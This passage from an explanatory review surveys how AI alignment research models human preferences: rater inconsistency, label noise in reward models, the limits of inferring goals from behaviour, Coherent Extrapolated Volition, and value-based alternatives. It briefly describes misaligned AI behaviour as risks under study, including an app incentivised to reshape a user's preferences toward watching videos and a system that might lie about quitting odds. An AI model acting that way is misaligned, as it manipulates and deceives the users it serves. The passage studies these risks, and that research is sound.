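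The result is also easy to misread as an error rate. The page showed only one of the two answers, so a rater could catch the swap only by remembering a text she had read once and had no stake in. She might have had a good reason for preferring one explanation of Lucifer's nickname and later forgotten which one she chose. In ordinary labeling, nobody swaps the answers, and the developer records the original choice. Asking people to choose again from the same pairs would better test whether that choice was stable. Wu also reports that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. That is more worrying for developers, although people with stable but different tastes would also disagree.

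Another of Wu's experiments tested how much wrong labels harm reward models. Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of about 160,000 comparisons released by Anthropic, then trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Wu measured the average gap between the models' scores for chosen and rejected answers in a separate set with correct labels. Wu estimated that this gap would halve when about 16% of the training labels were wrong for the smaller model, and 33% for the larger.

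A developer who checked only how often the model ranked pairs correctly would barely have noticed the wrong labels. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point when 10% of labels were wrong, and the smaller model's accuracy was still above 61% when 30% were wrong.

The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain this. Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time, and someone swaps a fifth of the labels at random. A now wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of the recorded comparisons. The fitted gap in scores falls from 0.85 to 0.49, but A is still ahead. Random errors shrink the gaps long before they reverse them, so a smaller gap is less serious if the scores are mainly used to identify the better answer.

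Label errors can still affect which answers a reward model picks. Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers to each of 200 questions, and judged the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The advantage over picking at random shrank as the share of wrong labels rose, and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Even then, the corrupted model gave its picks higher scores as it chose from more candidates.

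Which labels are wrong matters too. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's ability to tell good answers from bad, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of that ability intact. Raters probably make more mistakes on close pairs, but an unsure rater would get only about half of them wrong, so swapping all of them is a much harsher test than real rater error.

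### What a rating may contain

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether raters' responses are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response: non-attitudes, where the rater has no view to report; constructed preferences; measurement artifacts, which come from a fault in the process, such as a misread task; and genuine preferences, which reflect what the rater values, though they may not be fully settled.

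In a dataset called PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a rater had scored an identical answer to an identical question at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified these as follows:

| Kind of response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same friendly reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | 14 | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
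| Measurement artifact | 4 | Scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Scores of 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection |

The table covers only ratings already found to be inconsistent, so it doesn't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. Among all 683 pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated in PRISM, 20% had ratings that differed by 15 points or more.

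In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. By the same 15-point standard, 36% of 673 pairs of ratings were inconsistent. This overstates the problem, because a careful rater should score some of the paired requests differently. The ratings covered only seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of them one request was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs that meant the same thing, 71% of the pairs of ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

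On average, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points more harmful than the other half did. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests. Their inconsistency didn't simply cancel out, as random errors around a shared opinion would.

This doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Someone who gives every request a 95 is perfectly consistent by this measure and will also find nearly everything harmful. Filtering could favour people who make few distinctions over people who make many but are sometimes inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

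They also accept that stable preferences probably underlie many of the judgements developers collect, particularly when one answer is clearly better. They are more concerned about questions of value, such as harm and political neutrality, where survey researchers have long found people answering without a settled opinion. They think it can be defensible to train even on variable responses, for example by treating a choice of A over B in three-quarters of contexts as a weak preference.

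Consistency checks can also miss differences in how raters interpret a word. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Each can be perfectly consistent, but averaging their scores mixes answers to different questions.

Both datasets contain ratings, but developers mostly train on comparisons. People often put a higher price on one of two bets but choose the other, so the rate of inconsistency in ratings may not accurately predict the rate in comparisons.

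### Instability in the reward model

A reward model can have unstable preferences even if people don't. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines this as occurring when a change of wording reverses the model's ranking of two answers but not the human ranking. By contrast, the rater who scored two versions of the reactor request at 100 and 0 had unstable preferences herself. If people judged both versions alike and only the model's ranking flipped, the problem would be in what the model had learned.

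Researchers have to show both versions to people as well as to the model to tell these apart. In one of the paper's examples, a model changes its ranking after someone adds a warning that the better answer may be misleading and a reassurance that the worse one is safe. The paper assumes that such additions don't change the human ranking, but some readers would surely trust an answer less after seeing the warning.

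The opposite case is harder to notice, because a reward model trained on erratic choices will normally give the same text the same score every time, so it can look more stable than any of the people who trained it. Unreliable labels can also lead a model to rely on superficial features. As Wu corrupted more of the labels, up to 30%, the correlation between the scores and the length of the answers rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

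### Many goals fit the same behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers a person's goals from her actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that even if a person never wavered and a developer knew what she would do in every situation, the developer couldn't work out what she wants without further assumptions.

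They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores what she might do, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner includes all her skill, biases and weakness of will. Her behaviour is then p(R), and an observer who sees only the behaviour has to work out both parts. The argument runs:

1. Every reward function fits her behaviour, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and produces what she does anyway.
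2. The observer therefore needs a way to choose between pairs. An obvious one is to prefer the simplest, meaning the pair that the shortest computer program can describe.
3. Any pair that fits can generate her behaviour, so its description can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
4. Some absurd pairs are hardly longer than that.
5. A sensible pair is longer, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes.
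6. Reversing both parts of the sensible pair adds very little length, and gives a pair that fits equally well but has the opposite goals.

Five such pairs for the smoker would be:

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | By a fixed routine |
| To do exactly what she does | She always does what she most wants at that moment |
| To do anything except what she does | She always does what she least wants at that moment |
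| Health, friends and some calm | Sensibly, except that her craving often wins |
| The opposite of health, friends and calm | As in the row above, but treating every want as its reverse |

All five accounts predict the same smoking behaviour. Describing the first three takes little more than a list of what she does, and the second again gives a utility of 1 to whatever someone chose. Her friends would give the fourth account, but it is no simpler than the fifth.

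The first step is a simple proof, but the steps about simplicity are less rigorous. The length of a description depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest description. They argue that no reasonable language would work that way.

They conclude that anyone inferring goals from behaviour needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation alone can't provide. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that raters usually pick the answer they think is better, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. The same labels would also fit an implausible alternative, in which raters want bad answers but usually pick the better one by mistake.

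One reply is that people make such assumptions about each other all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and note that people often make the same judgments about who is being irrational. This suggests that people share assumptions that developers could build into an AI system. On this reading, the result counts only against learning values from observation without such assumptions.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that someone whose bias is known to the observer can reveal more about her goals than a perfectly rational person could. For example, a rater who never errs picks A every time, whether it is slightly or vastly better than B. In the Bradley-Terry model, a rater errs more often on close calls, so how often she picks A reveals the size of the difference. But the paper also found that mistaking a systematic bias for random error can be worse than not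 trying to infer a person's goals at all.

A system could instead try to learn people's biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports that learning how a person plans could work better than assuming the wrong bias. However, the method needed an approximate model of planning, and the loss from this approximation outweighed the gain from learning. The paper recommends combining data with what is already known about human biases, which again requires some assumptions.

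The smoker could also say that she wishes she didn't want cigarettes. To an observer who makes no assumptions, this is one more piece of behaviour, and a woman who loves her craving and always says the opposite of what she thinks would say the same thing. To learn from it, the observer must assume that people's reports about their own wants are usually sincere and roughly accurate. This modest assumption would count heavily against the first three pairs in the table. It would also let a system learn which of her wants she would rather not have, which her purchases alone could never show.

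## Models of human values that drop or loosen the single utility function

An AI system that accepted what a smoker says about herself would have more information about her, but also more contradictions to handle. She buys cigarettes, wishes she didn't want them, and ranks her evenings differently on Friday than on Monday. Some researchers want to turn conflicting evidence like this into one consistent utility function. Others want AI systems to aim at something other than satisfying preferences, or to account for how they change their users' preferences.

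### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", since Fred would choose B if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligent AI should start from the volition of humankind. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer developing together. It would then act where these predicted wishes agree. Strength would count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60%.

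Yudkowsky accounts for higher-order preferences by considering people's wishes to be different. In another of his examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting the people Steve hurts. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and made up the excuse. It also finds that Fred hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the killing out of Fred's volition. Similarly, the AI would ask whether the smoker wants her craving to count before working out what she wants overall. Her second-order preference could exclude the craving, but only if she would still have that preference after learning more, and a wish to quit that came only from guilt might not last.

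Yudkowsky expected the predictions to be messy. He used "spread" for cases where nobody can predict what a person would want, and "muddle" for self-contradiction, as when someone doesn't want a banana if he gets one but complains if he doesn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wishes to the person as she is now. All three should make the AI more cautious, especially about causing things rather than preventing them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

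The AI extrapolates how people revise what they want, so it can start even if their preferences are inconsistent and their final goals unclear. But the order of the revisions can affect the result. Suppose a smoker wishes she loved running, only because she mistakenly thinks runners live longer. If the AI first corrects her belief, the wish disappears. If it first predicts the person she wishes she were, that person loves running for its own sake and still loves it after learning the truth.

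Yudkowsky recognised that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each self-consistent, or might all lead to the same one. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal, that human values may not converge and that such a system is difficult to build. Nobody has built one. Within two days, Yudkowsky had come to doubt that his rules about agreement and influence belonged in the AI's starting design.

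Extrapolating people's collective volition need not produce a utility function, since people might be predicted to want some other kind of program. Yudkowsky also wrote that the collective volition would determine what the AI's own code should be, so it is not an outside target for an independent AI to satisfy. A reward model gives a system scores to aim for but does not determine whether scores should be used at all.

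### Adding up partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann had argued that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's goals. In 2019, Armstrong set out a plan for building a utility function from a person's inconsistent preferences. The Future of Life Institute's podcast page *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the assumptions and the AI does most of the inferring.

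Armstrong starts with "partial preferences", which compare two situations that differ in one respect, as a person imagines them. Someone may not want to go down an alley in case she gets mugged. Armstrong looks for these preferences in people's mental models, so his result about behaviour doesn't rule out finding them. The AI would then:

1. ask brief hypothetical questions to bring out more partial preferences, avoiding long conversations that might create new ones
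2. group similar preferences and extend them to every possible situation, so that a fear of mugging might become a dislike of violence and theft anywhere
3. give each preference a weight that reflects its strength, and add them up
4. raise or lower the weights according to the person's meta-preferences

A weak meta-preference need not overrule a strong love for someone. But a second-order preference adds weight to the first-order preferences it favours, so Bruckner's objection about the opera applies.

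*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises the method as combining preferences from the highest level down and updating the procedure after each level. This settles some questions of order but leaves others open. Suppose the smoker's craving has a weight of 6 in favour of smoking, and her concern for her lungs has a weight of 4 against. She has two meta-preferences. She wants the craving to count for half as much, and she wants to drop the weaker side of any conflict because she is tired of feeling torn.

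| Order | After the first step | After the second step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the craving, then drop the weaker side | Craving 3, lungs 4 | Lungs 4 | She doesn't smoke |
| Drop the weaker side, then halve the craving | Craving 6 | Craving 3 | She smokes |

Both rows have the same preferences and meta-preferences. The two meta-preferences are on the same level, so working from the top down doesn't settle which to apply first. Armstrong accepts that designers would face many such choices and hopes they won't matter much, as long as every version avoids disasters. Neither row describes a disaster, but the smoker might care which one she got.

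Adding weights also requires a common scale. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, but doubling the numbers for her wish for calm could make it outweigh her concern for her lungs. Armstrong suggests that the AI could use the trade-offs people already make in their heads. Those trade-offs seem to be among the least settled parts of a person's preferences. For example, an irrelevant number affected how much students would pay for wine.

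Extending preferences to every possible situation may be still harder. A person may value conscious happiness without being able to say which physical systems are conscious, and clustering her opinions won't settle that question. Armstrong agrees that current machine learning can't solve this problem. He offered the plan as a draft that still needed mathematics, code and experiments, and put the chance of this route leading to safe AI at 10% or a little more.

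### Norms for particular roles

According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject three assumptions: that preferences represent human values adequately, that rationality consists in satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that matching AI systems to preference data is a sound way to make them safe. They propose that stakeholders negotiate standards suited to an AI system's social role, and that the system follow those standards instead of preferences.

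A pharmacy's AI system might have a duty to ask about a customer's other medicines before it recommends nicotine patches. A newsagent's ordering system would not have that duty, but it might have to refuse to help sell cigarettes to children. Neither system needs to rank every way a smoker's evening could go. A standard for personal assistants could require them to stop showing a smoker cigarette offers once she asks for help with quitting, until she withdraws the request. The assistant would respect her second-order preference without weighing it against her craving or knowing her final goals. If circumstances changed, people could negotiate a new standard. The weakness is that people can only agree on rules for conflicts they foresee. When a duty to be honest conflicts with a duty to be kind, the system still has to rank them, at least for that case.

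*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) gives some evidence that people's wishes for AI depend on the situation. It analyses 1,500 short descriptions of how an AI model should behave, written for the PRISM dataset by English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. The crowdworkers often distinguished what the model should do by default from what it should do on request, which they couldn't have expressed by choosing between two answers. But the question had invited them to describe how the model should adapt to different contexts, so some may not have thought of the distinction themselves.

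Truthfulness, which 49% of them asked for, was the only value that at least a quarter requested. Some meant that the model should cite sources, others that it should rely on experts, and others that it should include unpopular views. Negotiators could therefore agree on a norm of truthfulness and still disagree about what it required.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, also reject matching AI to preferences, but they warn that people with harmful values may negotiate an agreement that endorses those values. They would train AI systems to be competent within requirements of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let people's differing values decide only what those requirements leave open. Without the honesty requirement, a system designed only to get results might lie to the smoker about her chances of quitting, since inflated confidence in a treatment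 can help people stick to it. If no benefit can justify even a tiny risk of dishonesty, the system's preferences violate the continuity axiom, so no ordinary expected-utility function represents them.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on value alignment but doesn't offer a finished model of its own. Most of the papers didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. The researchers had initially assumed that such papers would discuss human values, and added a question about it when few did. But they found the papers by following citations to four influential works, all closely connected with training AI systems on human judgements. A search that began with moral philosophy might have found more papers that define values and fewer that rely on preferences.

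### Thick models of value and the moral graph

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems and the companies, markets and governments around them to use "thick" representations, which record what people value together with their reasons for valuing it. A preference ranking can record that a woman puts her career before her relationships, but it can't show whether she is ambitious or has given in to social pressure. Edelman and colleagues argue that filtering the ranking, or adding meta-preferences to it, depends on a judgement from outside it, such as what counts as full information.

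They also doubt that developers can solve the problem by writing values down as plain text. Suppose a student asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam. A system told to be helpful might supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving answers, and all three could count as helpful.

A thick model would put conditions on what counts as a value. It might require a value to be part of living well instead of a means to it, which would exclude acquiring wealth. Values could support each other without all depending on one final goal. Integrity, for example, may require both honesty and courage. The model could also distinguish improvements in values from mere changes. A new value might be an improvement if it corrects an omission in the old one or explains how two conflicting values fit together. Respect for the person one is talking to, for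 instance, may explain when to be honest and when to be tactful.

The most concrete example in *Full-Stack Alignment*, by Edelman and colleagues, is the moral graph, which comes from an earlier study by co-author Oliver Klingefjord and others. In that study, a language model interviewed people about questions such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion. It encouraged them to reflect on what they would pay attention to in deciding how to answer her. Some who had at first wanted ChatGPT to tell her that the Bible forbids abortion went on to mention whether she could talk to trusted mentors and how her choice related to her faith and conscience.

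Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one of these values instead of another in that situation. The researchers used the judgements to build a graph of the values, and an algorithm identified the ones that people collectively considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their value wasn't among those identified as wisest.

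This makes the moral graph the only one of these proposals with results from members of the public. The 89% shows that people accepted the procedure, which is valuable in a dispute about abortion, but not that they held those values before the interview. Laddering interviews can lead people past what they care about most, and these interviews were designed to move people from slogans to personal considerations. The judgements about which values are wiser could also form a cycle, and the algorithm would then need another rule to choose a winner. The method doesn't include training a chatbot on the winning values. Edelman and colleagues themselves call thick models "still mostly theoretical".

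### When the system changes what people want

An AI system that people use every day may also change their values. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes work by Carroll and colleagues (2024) that models this mathematically. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward function stays fixed while the system acts. In Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the reward function can change at each step, and the system's actions affect how it changes.

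Suppose an app suggests how the smoker might spend her evenings. She now gives a walk a score of 3 and an evening of short videos a score of 1. If the app suggested videos for a month, she would come to give walks 1 and videos 5. If it suggests nothing, she will keep her present preferences and do each half the time. Her average scores would be:

| | By her present preferences | By the preferences the videos would give her |
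|---|---|---|
| App suggests walks | 3 | 1 |
| App suggests videos | 1 | 5 |
| App suggests nothing | 2 | 3 |

The app should suggest walks if it follows her present preferences. But if developers train it to maximize the scores she gives each evening, it should suggest videos, because after the first month she will give them a 5 every time. The app would then have an incentive to change her preferences.

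According to Kanwal and Tran, Carroll and colleagues show that common training methods favour a person's preferences from different moments. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the early preferences people reveal in demonstrations. Learning from human feedback favours the judgements people make after using the system, and recommender systems favour what engages people immediately.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious standard, under which a system may take an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function. The app could then suggest neither walks nor videos, because walks are worse than no suggestion by the later preferences and videos are worse by the present ones. Kanwal and Tran think this standard would often lead to inaction in real life.

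One approach assumes that useful systems will influence people and aims to limit how they do so. It divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and values. Second-order preferences belong mainly to the identity layer, but the layers do not correspond to orders of preference, and the values need not come from a single source.

The system would try to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, subject to five limits:

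- **Inner coherence:** the layers of her preferences should not conflict too much.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end of the period, she should not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences should not move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors that influence her preferences should not grow, on average.
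- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should preserve her options.

Kanwal and Tran call these limits "meta-preferences", but they restrict the system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and the smoker herself need not have any such preferences. The limits also depend on each other. Reflective endorsement alone would let the app suggest videos all month, because the woman she became would be glad it had. Bounded influence could prevent this.

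However, their formula for bounded influence restricts lasting change more than temporary change. At every step, it adds the distance between her preferences and what they would otherwise have been. With weekly steps, an app that permanently reduced her craving by one unit would use 52 units of its allowance in a year, while a one-week reduction of the same size would use only 1. The formula makes no exception for changes she asked for. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing people with how they would develop without intervention works badly for addiction. They call their model a sketch, leave most of its quantities unspecified, and report no test of it.

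### If the meta-preferences change too

A person's meta-preferences may change as easily as her other preferences, whereas designers can keep their own limits fixed. Suppose the smoker wants to lose her craving on Monday, but by Friday she thinks that wish is only guilt. Armstrong's method produces a utility function for a person at a particular time, so it would correctly give cigarettes less weight on Monday than on Friday. He wants to fix a synthesis early because he expects human preferences to become stable soon anyway, and he would rather start from something stable than let them drift there at random. But fixing it early makes the AI's choice of day more important.

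A person could tell a system to follow whichever wish she has when she is rested, but that is a third-order preference, and it may change too. In *Stanovich on CEV*, a third-order judgement against John's wish to quit could gradually wear that wish away. A system that asked John every week which of his preferences to strengthen might speed this up, and his first answer could depend on how he felt that morning.

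Some meta-preferences could be unstable even if nothing else about the person changed. Armstrong gives the example of someone who wants her values to be complex. That wish is simple, so acting on it could undermine it. A wish for a simple moral system could keep strengthening itself. To avoid such loops, Armstrong fixes the initial method in advance and lets each meta-preference affect only the preferences below it. He doesn't resolve how to handle some preferences that refer to themselves.

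A system could also act only where the smoker's wishes on Monday and Friday agree. She would probably object on both days if it secretly cancelled her cigarette order, but she might want a reminder about the clinic's pill on only one of them. This approach amounts to representing her with a set of utility functions. It has the same drawback as the cautious standard for the app, since the more her wishes vary, the less the system may do. For it to do more, someone has to decide which of her attitudes to hold fixed while the others change.

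### The utility function as an approximation

Someone can accept that people don't have utility functions and still want AI systems to use them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that human psychology doesn't run on utility functions, so using one involves some mismatch, but he was more worried about leaving out parts of what people value. He imagined a person's values as a sum of 245 parts, of which programmers copy only ten. Small errors in those ten would matter less than leaving out the other 235.

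Armstrong aims for a utility function because he thinks a system that can modify itself is more likely to preserve one than a looser set of preferences. A utility function is also easier to transfer between systems and situations. He argues that even a poor approximation could avoid terrible outcomes. Suppose an AI ended all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Anyone can see that most people wouldn't want this, so a very intelligent AI could see it too.

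This argument assumes that the AI is trying to work out what the full method would recommend. If it is only maximising a rough function someone gave it, it could know that people would be horrified and still have no reason to stop. The argument also covers only mistakes that people would recognise as mistakes.

Whether an approximation is good enough depends on what people use it for. A function that includes the smoker's calm and the health of her lungs but omits her friends would do little harm if people used it only to recommend ways to spend a ten-minute break. It might suggest chewing gum alone when she would rather walk with colleagues. If a powerful system used the same function to choose her job and where she lived, she could end up lonely, even if she was calm and healthy.

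A system can reduce the danger by remaining uncertain about which function is right. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the smoker wants help with quitting. Replacing the cigarettes in her shopping order with gum would be worth 4 to her if she does and −6 if she doesn't, while leaving the order alone would be worth 0. Replacing them without asking has an expected value of

0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.

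If asking annoys her by 1 unit and she answers accurately, the system can replace the cigarettes only if she wants that, and asking has an expected value of

0.7 × 4 − 1 = 1.8.

It should therefore ask whether she wants help. A system certain that she wanted help would have no reason to ask, and if those odds were accurate, it would be wrong 30% of the time.

Uncertainty makes the approximation safer, but the system still acts on a single utility function. Until the smoker answers, that function is an average of two others and depends on how the designer scaled them. The calculation also assumes that she already has a preference. If she forms one only when the system asks, her reply could make the system more confident without making it more accurate. Keeping her options open, as Kanwal and Tran recommend, still makes sense in that case because it gives her time to make up her own mind.
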